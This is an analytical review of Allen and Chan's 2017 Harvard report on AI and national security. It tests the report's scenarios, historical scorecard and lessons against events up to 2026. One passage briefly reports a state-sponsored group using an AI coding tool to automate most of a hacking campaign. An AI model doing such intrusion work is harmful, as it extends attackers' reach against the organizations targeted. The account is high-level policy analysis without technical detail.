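# Allen and Chan's 2017 report on AI and national security, and its lessons from nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology

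## What the report is and why it ranks AI with nuclear weapons

*Artificial Intelligence and National Security* is a report on how advances in artificial intelligence (AI) could change the military, intelligence and economic position of the United States, and what the US government should do in response. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote it for Jason Matheny, then director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs at Harvard's Kennedy School published it in July 2017. Allen and Chan argue that AI will change national security at least as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology did. They study how the government handled those four technologies, draw five lessons for AI, and make eleven recommendations.

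Allen and Chan had both taken joint degrees at the Kennedy School and Harvard Business School. Their advisers were Joseph Nye, the political scientist who coined the term "soft power", and Gautam Mukunda, who studies leadership. Matheny, the client, asked for a "whole of government" view, so only one of the eleven recommendations names IARPA, while most are addressed to the Department of Defense and others to the State Department, the National Security Council and the federal standards agency, NIST.

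The report probably began as a student project. Kennedy School public policy students write their theses as advice to a real client, and the report's named client and faculty advisers fit that pattern. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that Allen had joined as an adjunct fellow by July 2017, says in its biography *Gregory C. Allen* that his master's thesis won a Belfer Center award. But CNAS does not name the thesis, and the Belfer Center lists the report simply among its papers, so the student origin is an inference. Either way, the report is advice to an official and has no authority as government policy.

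In March 2016, the year before Allen and Chan's report appeared, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, years before many specialists had expected a machine to do so. The Obama White House then published several studies of AI, including one on lost jobs and a possible safety net for displaced workers. It was still discussing a study of military uses, Allen said, according to Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change War* (2017). The Pentagon had commissioned a study of AI from JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government. In January 2017, as the Federation of American Scientists noted, the Pentagon also announced a demonstration of micro-drone swarms that could make decisions collectively and adapt their formation in flight. Allen and Chan adapted their framework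 from a summer study on AI run by the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares the long-term military prospects of the United States and its rivals.

The Chinese government released a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 on July 20, 2017, the same week that the report came out. The report was available by July 18, according to a trade-press notice, Defense & Aerospace Report's *Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs* (2017). The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) later opened with the July 20 release. Clark (2017), in the newsletter *Import AI*, called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment" and credited it with helping to provoke the plan.

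The report has three parts. The first explains why AI could transform national security, the second goes through the four earlier technologies, and the third gives recommendations. The recommendations have three goals: to preserve US technological leadership, support peaceful use of AI, and manage catastrophic risks.

### What "on a par with nuclear weapons" means

For Allen and Chan, a technology is transformative when it leads to large changes in the strategy, organization, priorities and spending of the people who run national security. Nuclear weapons pass that test. So do computers, which have never flattened a city. The comparison therefore concerns how far a government has to rearrange itself, and AI could match nuclear weapons on this measure without any AI weapon of similar destructive power. (Destructive potential is one of five dimensions on which they compare the technologies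 separately.)

Allen and Chan write in the executive summary that future progress in AI "has the potential" to be transformative, then make the stronger claim a line later that it will be at least as consequential as the four earlier cases. Their evidence better supports the weaker claim. It consists mostly of reasons why some activity should become cheaper or faster, and of scenarios built on those reasons. Good reasons of this kind can show that a large change is possible, but not when it will happen or how large it will be. Another objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a bomb, but this bears more on the choice of historical cases than on the size of the effect.

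Allen and Chan call their scenarios provocations and say they are not predictions. A fairer test of each scenario is therefore whether its mechanism has turned out to work and whether an official who took it seriously in 2017 would have been better prepared, not whether it matches the world of 2026.

### Military superiority

Allen and Chan argue that AI changes military power by making new capabilities possible and by making existing ones affordable to more actors. Their example of the second effect is a commercial drone that delivers packages over long distances. The same drone could deliver a bomb, which would give weak states and terrorist groups a form of long-range precision strike that only rich militaries had before.

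Allen and Chan make an arithmetic error in their argument about drones. They price a high-end military aircraft at $100 million and a small drone at $1,000, and write that a military could have a million drones for the price of one aircraft. The correct number is 100,000. The argument does not really depend on the difference, because an American destroyer has fewer than a hundred launch cells for missiles, and 100,000 drones would use up its missiles as surely as a million would. The price comparison also has more important omissions. A $1,000 drone in 2017 could fly for about half an hour with a light load, so somebody had to bring it close to the target, and the price did not cover explosives, operators, or software good enough to replace the operators.

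The war in Ukraine has since provided a large-scale test. Ukraine now makes millions of small drones a year. In June 2025 its agents hid 117 of them in trucks, drove the trucks close to several Russian air bases and struck strategic bombers, some of them thousands of kilometers from the front. Cheap machines destroyed very expensive ones, as Allen and Chan had imagined. But trucks carried the drones most of the way and people did much of the steering, so the attack's success owed more to low cost and good planning than to AI. Autonomy now seems to be growing more important. Allen (2025), in *Fireside Chat with Gregory Allen*, described a shift in military AI from its first uses, in computer vision and speech recognition, to a focus on autonomous weapons.

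In cyberspace, AI could do work that now requires scarce, skilled people. Security specialists use the term "advanced persistent threat" for an attacker, usually a state, that breaks into a network and stays there unnoticed for months. This takes people who can find a flaw, write code that exploits it, move from machine to machine and cover their tracks. A government that wants to attack twice as many targets needs roughly twice as many of them. Once software can do the work, the attacker can copy the software, and the remaining limit is the money to run it. Allen and Chan expected that such operations might one day be for sale on the black market. States already hold back least in cyberspace. Russia seldom risks entering US airspace but has often crossed into US networks, as Allen pointed out in the remarks Nextgov reported.

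This mechanism now works, at least in part. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against about thirty organizations, with the model doing 80 to 90 percent of the work and people stepping in at a few decision points. The group broke into a small number of its targets. Its members were skilled operators with state backing, so the case is weaker evidence for the black-market scenario, in which the buyer needs no skill. Defenders can automate too. Allen and Chan list cyber defense among the tasks that machine learning could already take over in 2017, so automating attacks does not necessarily give attackers an overall advantage.

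How far all this spreads depends on where military AI comes from. Allen told the Reddit audience that stealth aircraft were so costly and complicated that nobody else could build them, whereas AI "might be cheap and easy" and available to everyone through commercial technology. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) considers both this possibility and its opposite, in which military uses are hard to derive from commercial products and the first countries to develop them, likely existing powers such as the United States and China, keep a larger advantage. The evidence so far is mixed. Small drones have spread to almost everyone, while the most capable AI models come from American and Chinese companies that can pay for enormous amounts of computing.

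### Information superiority

AI helps intelligence agencies collect and analyze data. The clearest example in 2017 was satellite imagery, where analysts spent long hours on pictures that image-recognition software could sort for them. Allen and Chan give equal weight to AI's ability to create data, some of which will be false.

Allen and Chan argue that recordings have counted as good evidence because few people could afford to forge them. Filming a real event has long been cheap, while faking a convincing film has been expensive. As AI makes forgery cheaper, a false recording can come to cost less than a reliable true one, and a recording alone then proves very little. An intelligence agency would have more sources than ever and more trouble deciding which to believe. Allen and Chan expected the damage to reach many other institutions that depend on trust.

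Forgery has become cheaper, as Allen and Chan predicted, but whether trust falls as a result seems to depend on what else people can check. In March 2022 hackers released a fake video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell soldiers to lay down their arms. The video was crude, Ukrainian officials had warned of something like it, and Zelensky responded within hours with a video of his own. Two years later an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the firm's finance chief, were forgeries. An earlier message had made the employee suspicious, but the familiar faces on the call removed the doubt. An employee who relies on one channel lacks the kind of public correction a head of state can make. The harm from forgery therefore depends on how easily people can check what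 they see as well as how easily others can fake it, and the 2017 report's argument is less developed on checking.

### Economic superiority

The third route is slower but could have the largest effect. Allen and Chan think that advances in AI could bring a new industrial revolution, because AI speeds up invention. For example, it can help researchers find new materials and drugs sooner. AI research is also a kind of invention, so better AI should help people build better AI. A country with a lead in AI could therefore improve faster than others and extend its lead.

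Both parts of this mechanism have been borne out. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind received part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists had previously needed months or years of laboratory work to determine. In May 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a coding system that ran on its Gemini models and found a way to make Gemini's training slightly faster. This was an example of the loop that Allen and Chan had described, though their mechanism does not specify how fast such a loop can run.

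Allen and Chan are less hopeful about what the revolution would do to workers. They cite a prediction by Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, that a third of American men between 25 and 54 may be out of work by 2050. As of 2026, it is too early to judge that prediction. They also suggest that highly automated countries could suffer something like the "resource curse". Governments that live on oil money often rule badly because they depend little on their citizens' work and taxes, and a government that lived on income from machines might do the same.

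Their expectation that population will matter less for national power, and that small countries with an edge in AI will "punch far above their weight", also looks doubtful. Ukraine has done so with drones but has still been short of soldiers for much of the war. No small country has yet taken the lead in building the most capable models.

None of the three routes requires general AI, a system that could match people across the whole range of mental work. Allen and Chan say that most researchers put it decades away, and they base their argument on narrow systems that do one task well. Allen told the Reddit audience that general AI would need techniques beyond deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo. Since then, deep learning has produced large language models, and a single one can write software, translate, read images and solve hard mathematical problems. People disagree on whether to call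 this general AI. But a planner who took "decades away" to mean that only single-purpose tools would matter until the 2040s would have planned badly. The report was too cautious on this point, which if anything strengthens the first premise.

The three-way division has also lasted. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, sorts AI's effects into deterrence and the use of force, the resources behind national power, and states' ability to understand their surroundings. These categories are close to Allen and Chan's military, economic and information superiority. The similarity is some evidence that people in the field find the categories useful, but it is weak evidence for the size of AI's effects, because the interviews record what officials expect and OpenAI has a commercial interest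 in governments thinking AI is important.

### Reception in 2017

The report got attention quickly for a think-tank paper. WIRED covered it on July 19 in Simonite's *AI Could Revolutionize War as much as Nukes* (2017), and Allen discussed it the next day on a CNAS podcast, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017). Some coverage presented provocations as predictions. On August 23 The Washington Times (2017) listed robot assassins, driverless car bombs and swarms of kamikaze drones as "coming" weapons, and wrote in its first sentence that AI "ultimately could destroy humanity". The same day, Allen and a CNAS colleague, Paul Scharre, took questions on Reddit in a session the think tank had announced as *Reddit AMA* (2017). In Nextgov's much calmer account of the session, Allen said the technology was far from consciousness and from replacing human soldiers, but would still force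 the US military to rethink its main strategies.

Vladimir Putin drew more attention to the subject on September 1, 2017, when he told schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Four days later Allen cited the report in a CNAS commentary, *Putin and Musk are right* (2017), and wrote that national security leaders in the United States, China and elsewhere increasingly shared Putin's view. Analysts were more divided, however. In April 2018 the Congressional Research Service found that a few expected AI to have minimal effect on combat, while a larger number expected at least an evolutionary effect, and perhaps a revolutionary one. Allen and Chan, who compared AI to nuclear weapons, were at the revolutionary end of that range.

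## How the report compares the four technologies with AI

Allen and Chan compare AI with nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology to develop their advice. They profile each of the four technologies, give a short label to the US government's way of managing it, and grade that management on a scorecard. They also profile AI so that officials can see which earlier problems are likely to recur.

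### Profiles, approaches and grades

A technology profile has five dimensions. Destructive potential is the harm the technology could do. Cost is what a country or group would have to spend on a useful capability, and complexity is how much scarce skill they would need to build it. Dual-use potential is high when civilian and military users need the same knowledge and equipment. The difficulty of espionage and monitoring is how hard it is for outsiders to find out what somebody is building. For example, a satellite can detect the heat from a reactor that makes plutonium, but a factory that grows bacteria looks much the same whether it makes vaccines or weapons.

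These features affect which policies can work. A government can limit the spread of an expensive technology by controlling the rare materials it requires, as long as officials can detect people who evade the controls. If a technology is cheap and easy to hide, the government relies much more on the people who work on it to accept limits.

Allen and Chan sum up the government's handling of each technology in a phrase. The nuclear program was an all-out government effort, in which the state paid for the research, kept it secret and owned the materials. Aerospace was a public-private partnership, in which companies built the aircraft while the government bought many of them, paid for research and regulated safety. They call the approach to computers and networks "seeding and harvesting" because the government funded early research, let private industry develop it and then bought the results.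 Biotechnology was a case of voluntary restraint, in which the United States gave up biological weapons and scientists accepted limits on some of their experiments.

Allen and Chan use the scorecard to judge each approach against their three goals. The table lists the approaches with the main evidence on each goal.

| Technology | Management approach | Preserve US leadership | Support peaceful use | Manage catastrophic risks |
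|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | All-out government effort | The US built the first bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949 | About thirty countries run nuclear power plants | No use in war since 1945, but several near misses |
| Aerospace | Public-private partnership | US manufacturers and air power have stayed at or near the front | Air travel became cheap and common | Graded a success: crash rates fell and the US kept up with rival air forces |
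| Cyber | Seeding and harvesting | US companies lead much of the software and internet industry | The internet became part of daily life | Networks remain open to attack |
| Biotechnology | Voluntary restraint | US universities and companies lead much of the field | New medicines and crops | No mass-casualty attack, but a secret Soviet weapons program |

Biotechnology illustrates how the report moves from a technology's profile to its grade. Its destructive potential is high, because a contagious disease could kill far more people than its makers intended. It costs much less than nuclear technology and requires less scarce skill. Medicine and weapons draw on the same knowledge, and outsiders find it hard to tell which a laboratory is working on. A rich country has little to gain from a biological arms race, since poorer countries could copy its weapons and reduce its advantage. Restraint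 therefore suited American interests even if other countries did not join in.

As the table indicates, restraint did well on the first two goals, but the third is harder to grade. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly built the largest program in history, so American restraint did not restrain the country that mattered most. US intelligence agencies have also disagreed about whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident. If it did, a grade based only on weapons would leave out the worst failure in the field.

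### A yardstick that changes from row to row

The grades for catastrophic risk are hard to compare because Allen and Chan do not measure the same thing for each technology. They count near misses against nuclear management, though none ended in a detonation. They count the continuing vulnerability of networks against cyber, though no cyberattack has killed people on a large scale. They rate aerospace a success based on crash rates and on keeping up with rival air forces. But crashes are not catastrophes on the scale of a nuclear war, and keeping up with rivals belongs under leadership, a separate goal.

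If bombing counted, aerospace would have the worst record of the four technologies by deaths. Conventional bombing killed several times as many people in the Second World War as the two atomic bombs did, and aircraft dropped the atomic bombs too. If standing vulnerability counts, as it does for cyber, then long-range missiles, which are aerospace products, have to count too. They have left every American city open to a strike at about half an hour's notice since around 1960.

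Allen and Chan could reply that the scorecard covers what the US government managed, and that American bombers did what the government wanted. That would excuse American bombing but not Soviet missiles. This matters for AI because the aerospace grade makes public-private partnership look like the approach to copy. If all four technologies are judged by the same standard, partnership still has a good record on leadership and peaceful use, but a poor one on catastrophe.

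### What four cases can establish

Even with consistent grades, four cases could not show which feature of a technology caused which result, because there are more dimensions than cases and each management approach appears only once. If voluntary restraint worked in biotechnology, the reason might be the low cost of the weapons, generals' doubts about using them, or the small number of scientists involved, and the scorecard fits each explanation equally well.

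Changes within a single technology are better evidence because more stays the same. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, describes two such changes. Scientists kept to a pause on certain genetic experiments in the 1970s, but calls for a pause on heritable changes to human embryos did not stop a Chinese scientist from announcing the first gene-edited babies in 2018. The debate over embryos involved more people, more money and ethical disputes that measuring risk could not settle. With encryption, the US government at first persuaded universities and companies to accept limits. That agreement broke down, and export controls then cost American companies sales and left weak encryption in products for decades. In both cases, the rules held while the people subject to them agreed on the danger, and worked much less well once that agreement ended.

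Vermeer's ratings also show how much a technology's profile depends on what an analyst includes in the case. Vermeer rates genetic engineering as not dual-use because the study deliberately excludes biological weapons. Vermeer gives the internet a "no" for security risks because its designers foresaw few of them, whereas Allen and Chan count its vulnerability against cyber policy. None of these ratings is a mistake, but an official who read only the ratings would draw opposite lessons from the two studies.

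The choice of cases is another problem. All four technologies became important, so the scorecard can't help an official judge whether a promising technology will become important. Chemical weapons would have been a useful additional case. Like biological weapons, they are fairly cheap and ordinary industry can produce them. Yet a treaty with inspectors has covered them since 1997, and by 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that member states had declared. The treaty has not fully succeeded, since Syria still used chemical weapons in its civil war, but it suggests that the difficulty of monitoring depends partly on how much access countries agree to give one another.

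Allen and Chan also grade everything by American interests, and they grade leadership and risk separately, although their first goal, preserving American leadership, can work against their third, reducing risk. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarizes a RAND study of this conflict by Boudreaux and colleagues. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it looked like a way to make American dominance permanent. They also conclude that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from everyone else. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what stability would mean.

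### Whether AI is the wrong kind of technology to compare

Critics of the nuclear comparison often point out that AI is a general-purpose technology. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) examines what this means for military power. A general-purpose technology has much room for improvement, a variety of uses across many industries, and large benefits that depend on changes in other technologies. Computers qualify, but screws don't, because almost every industry uses them but only to fasten things together. Nuclear weapons are far too narrow to qualify. Ding and Dafoe also exclude aircraft, though they admit that the boundary is fuzzy and that some scholars would include them.

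Their main case is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and dropped the system of shafts and belts. Armed forces also took decades to absorb electricity, and they benefited indirectly from more productive factories. In 1904 the Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat, but Russia had a weak electrical industry and could not keep up with Britain. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

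The objection weakens the scorecard more than the idea of learning from history. The United States managed electricity through utility regulators, technical standards, engineering schools and programs to bring power to farms, so there was no single "management approach" to grade. AI policy may well end up looking similar. Among Allen and Chan's four cases, computers are the closest match, which makes "seeding and harvesting" more relevant than the Manhattan Project. Ding and Dafoe would also expect AI's effects to be slower and broader than a comparison with the atomic bomb suggests. Allen and Chan allow for some of this in their argument about economic superiority. Military scholars have also overlooked electricity. Ding and Dafoe cite a review of 60 cases of military innovation that does not mention it.

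Horowitz and Kahn (2025) make a related criticism in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an article for AI Frontiers. They argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old, crude weapon changes its position in the world, whereas AI's strategic value comes in degrees. Keeping a country from getting its first bomb is therefore a clear goal, but keeping it from "having AI" has little meaning.

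Hatz defends such comparisons in a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI, including Allen and Chan's. Hatz finds that much of the comparisons' value does not depend on a close resemblance between the technologies. Nuclear history supplies concepts that can be adapted to AI. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues turned mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. Nuclear history also provides warnings about policies that failed or would not transfer. And it widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss, since American officials in 1946 seriously proposed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

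This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a list of differences settles the matter, but it is less useful for the scorecard. Hatz selected works whose authors had already decided to draw lessons from nuclear history, so the review can show how people use the comparison but not how often the resulting advice is right. Warnings also require an accurate account of why something failed. Many writers argue, for instance, that AI has not had its Hiroshima, a disaster that would persuade governments to cooperate. An article from RWTH Aachen, a German university, argues that this story is too simple because the shock of the bombings was not the only thing that convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If so, the absence of an AI disaster is weaker evidence about the chances of a treaty than these writers suppose.

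Allen and Chan are cautious about how much history can teach, and Hatz cites them on the need for humility. Hatz also repeats a warning from the philosopher Toby Ord, who has studied the development of the atomic bomb, that history doesn't directly show what would have happened otherwise. The scorecard is useful for raising questions about AI, but its grades are weak evidence for any particular policy.

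### AI's "worst-case" profile, re-scored

Allen and Chan describe AI as a possible worst case because it may combine the features that most trouble governments. It could do great harm, cost little, require little skill, have both civilian and military uses, and be hard to monitor. Much of this still looks right. The main change since 2017 is that building a leading model and using a finished one have become very different activities.

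| Dimension | Allen and Chan's profile (2017) | Re-scored on evidence from 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive potential | High | High, but mostly through other technologies |
| Cost | Potentially low | Very high to build a leading model, low to run a released one |
| Complexity | Potentially low | High to build or to adopt across an army, low for a single user |
| Dual-use potential | High | High |
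| Difficulty of espionage and monitoring | High | Moderate for large data centers, high for copied models |

AI's destructive potential is hard to score on its own, because much of the harm would come through cyberattacks or biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. This precaution does not show that the model could have given that help, but it suggests that AI can make biotechnology more dangerous by lowering the skill needed to misuse it. Separate profiles of the technologies miss this interaction. Vermeer noted in 2024 that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigor of those for nuclear war, which is a reason to be less confident in AI's score than in the nuclear one.

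The score for cost needs the largest change, because the leading edge of AI is no longer cheap. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of training GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, at more than $100 million. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on data centers over four years. The Manhattan Project cost a little over $30 billion in today's money, though its cost is not strictly comparable with that of the data centers, because most of their planned computing is for serving customers as well as for research.

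Allen and Chan were closer to the truth about everyone behind the leaders. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending under $6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier experiments and the purchase of chips. It then published the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so others could use it without paying to train it. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model small enough for a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, finds the same pattern in earlier computing revolutions, where production stayed concentrated while use spread widely.

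Vermeer's study offers a useful way to handle this split by matching policies to possible kinds of AI. If dangerous AI is expensive and depends on physical resources that governments can control, parts of nuclear governance may work. If it is easy to develop, Vermeer looks to genetic engineering, where trusted bodies helped researchers agree on limits, and warns against repeating the government's fight over encryption. The best open-weight models are now some months behind the leading closed ones, so a dangerous capability could start in the first situation and soon move into the second. A policy built only for the first would delay the problem without solving it.

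Complexity also differs between using a model and training one. A person can now get useful work from a model by writing to it in ordinary language, whereas training a leading model takes large teams of scarce specialists. Military use is more complex than a single user's experience would suggest. Ding and Dafoe's account of electricity implies that armed forces need engineers, suppliers and new ways of working before a general-purpose technology changes much, so countries with the same model may get very different military value from it.

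The report's high score for AI on dual use still holds. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which sell general-purpose models to the public. Dual use makes arms control harder, because a treaty that limits only military AI needs a way to distinguish it from civilian AI. Hatz describes Hickey's proposal, drawn from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart by technical means. With a general-purpose model, the only difference may be the instructions it receives.

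Allen and Chan's claim that AI has "few if any physical markers" has held up worst. Training a leading model now takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which come from a few companies and draw as much power as a town. Hatz reports two studies that build on this. Baker (2023) compared AI with nuclear arms control and concluded that verification might become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues (2024) argued that chips are a better target for regulation than data or algorithms because they are physical and their supply chain is concentrated. They also noted that the comparison with uranium is limited, since chips give off no radiation and there is no nuclear equivalent of a trained model that anyone can copy.

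Outsiders have already used physical markers to monitor AI facilities. In 2025 an environmental group flew a thermal camera over xAI's data center in Memphis and found 33 gas turbines running, although the company had applied for permits for 15. Inspectors could use similar methods to estimate how much computing a site can support, but they couldn't tell from the turbines' heat what the chips are computing. Small shipments of chips are much harder to track than large buildings. Monitoring was so poor that CNAS could only estimate that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

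Horowitz and Kahn doubt that chips will remain a bottleneck, and Vermeer warns that control of hardware may fail if people can eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers. Allen and Chan's description is still accurate for a model that already exists, because somebody can copy its weights onto a few drives and satellites would not detect the copying.

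## The five lessons and the history behind them

Allen and Chan draw five lessons from the four technologies. Each is a short rule backed by one or two historical episodes, so a reader can check the episodes separately from the rule. Several episodes happened differently from how Allen and Chan describe them, and in a few of those cases the corrected version supports the lesson better.

### Radical technology brings radical policy ideas

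Allen and Chan argue that a sufficiently disruptive technology makes governments consider measures that would have seemed absurd a few years earlier. They cite the nuclear age, when American officials proposed handing atomic energy to an international body, prominent people called for a preventive war against the Soviet Union, and the president acquired sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. They expect AI to lead to equally extreme ideas.

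*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) shows that international control of nuclear weapons was a serious option only briefly. In March 1946, a group of State Department consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear facility. The United States would hand over its own bombs in stages. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. The version he presented in June 1946 added swift punishment for violators, removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, and required a survey of Soviet resources before the United States revealed anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of that year, less than a year after Hiroshima, the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating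 for propaganda purposes.

Support for preventive war developed more slowly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and generals such as Curtis LeMay argued for it in the late 1940s, but public support grew noticeably only after 1950. By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, so an attack could no longer prevent it from getting one. One reason for the earlier calm was that Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviets would need twenty years. They needed four, as the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had suggested in 1944. Zaidi and Dafoe put much of the blame for the bad estimate on secrecy, because Groves could answer critics by pointing out that they had not seen the evidence.

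Sole presidential authority began as a restraint on the military. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express approval. This is the only one of Allen and Chan's three examples that became lasting policy, and it caused much less debate at the time than the other two.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the technology. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that a spectacular technology and a sense of crisis in world politics both help radical proposals, and both were present in 1945. Aviation fits the same pattern, since proposals to control it also came in a period marked by world wars. Cambridge University Press (2021), introducing a book by Zaidi, describes proposals between 1920 and 1950 to put first aviation and then atomic energy under international control. Some of the aviation ideas entered Article 45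 of the UN Charter, although the UN never formed an air force.

People have proposed radical policies for AI without a war to prompt them. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an international agency for the most powerful AI, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. The same year the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. No government adopted either proposal, so the lesson seems more useful for predicting proposals than government action.

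### Arms races can be managed but not always avoided

Allen and Chan think armed forces will find AI as hard to resist as they found aircraft, and that preventing its wider military use is "likely impossible". They recommend that governments aim to manage it safely instead. Their main evidence is the 1899 Hague declaration against dropping explosives from balloons, which they call "quickly abandoned". But they write in their appendix that all the European great powers observed it for the five years it was in force, and that an attempt to renew it failed.

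Neither account is quite right. The original text, reproduced in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*, states the time limit in its title. The ban applied only in wars between its parties and lapsed if an outsider joined the fighting. Germany, France, Russia, Austria-Hungary and Italy ratified it, but Britain does not appear among the parties in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. The declaration expired on schedule in September 1905. Its parties had given up very little by complying. Russia and Japan, both parties, fought a major war in those years, but neither had aircraft fit for bombing. The American delegate William Crozier had proposed the time limit because he thought balloons were too inaccurate to be of military use but expected them to improve, according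 to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026).

By the second Hague conference in 1907, steerable airships had arrived. The conference still adopted a new ban on aerial bombing, with the support of 27 of 44 states, to last until the end of a third conference. That conference never met, so the ban is formally still in force. But France, then the leading air power, opposed it, and Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan also did not join. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* lists Britain and the United States, which both had negligible military air programs, among the countries that ratified. Italy was therefore not breaking any ban on aerial bombing when an Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an airplane, over Libya in 1911.

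This history supports Allen and Chan's pessimism better than the version in their report does. Governments accepted a ban while bombing from the air was nearly useless, and those with the most to gain from bombing refused to renew the ban once it became useful. France instead proposed extending an existing rule against bombarding undefended towns to attacks "by any means whatsoever". The air powers could accept that rule because it let them keep their aircraft, but it did little to protect cities in the two world wars.

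The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 is a counterexample. The United States had worked on these weapons for more than 25 years, and field tests suggested that they could be effective over large areas. But biological weapons are a much narrower category than military AI. The Stanley Center's *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that militarizing AI is no more worrying in itself than militarizing computers or electricity, but that particular uses, such as lethal autonomous weapons or a role in nuclear operations, could be harmful. "Likely impossible" is a reasonable judgment about military AI as a whole, but governments might still be able to give up some of its uses.

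Nuclear weapons are the best example of managing an arms race, although the limits came late. Zaidi and Dafoe count fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959, and the two superpowers first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972. AI may be harder to manage. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, whereas better AI may keep being useful. Inspection is another difficulty. In 1946, any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet secrets and made Soviet facilities easier to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore doubt that better diplomacy could have saved the Baruch Plan.

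Analysts also disagree about whether competition in AI is an arms race. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cited two common pieces of evidence for a race, China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. But it also compared AI to electricity, as Ding and Dafoe later did, and a plan to lead an industry is not necessarily a plan to arm. Paul Scharre, Allen's former CNAS colleague, argued in 2021 that the label was wrong because rivals in an arms race raise their military spending unusually fast in response to each other, and AI was then a small part of defense budgets. He still worried that rivals would rush unsafe systems into service.

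The case for calling competition in AI an "arms race" has become stronger since the 2017 report. In 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow Chinese military progress. But most of the money for AI still comes from companies that want to sell it to civilians, so the term describes only part of the competition.

### Government has to promote industry and restrain it

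In 1946 the British government allowed Rolls-Royce to sell Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers copied the engine and used it in the MiG-15, which fought American pilots in Korea a few years later. Allen and Chan cite the sale as evidence that people can die when a government overlooks the military value of a commercial product.

The Nene is an awkward example of a government failing to restrain a company, because British ministers approved the sale to gain trade and better relations with Moscow. The Soviet Union also had its own jet designers and captured German engines, so the sale probably just saved it time on an engine it could eventually have built itself. Exporting the Nene helped the West too, since an American version built under license powered the US Navy's Panther, which also fought in Korea.

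American export rules for cryptography erred in the opposite direction. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, and into the 1990s it generally let companies export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of these keys in eight days. The rules caused the lost sales that Vermeer describes, and they failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners, who could write their own. The government lifted most of the rules in 2000.

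The difference is how easily others could make the product. An engine was hard to build without samples, while a competent programmer could write encryption software from published mathematics. In AI, advanced chips are like the engine, and published training methods are like the mathematics. A trained model resembles both, since it is very hard to make and very easy to copy. Allen and Chan are right that officials have to promote and restrain the same industry, but the rule doesn't help them decide which to do in a given case.

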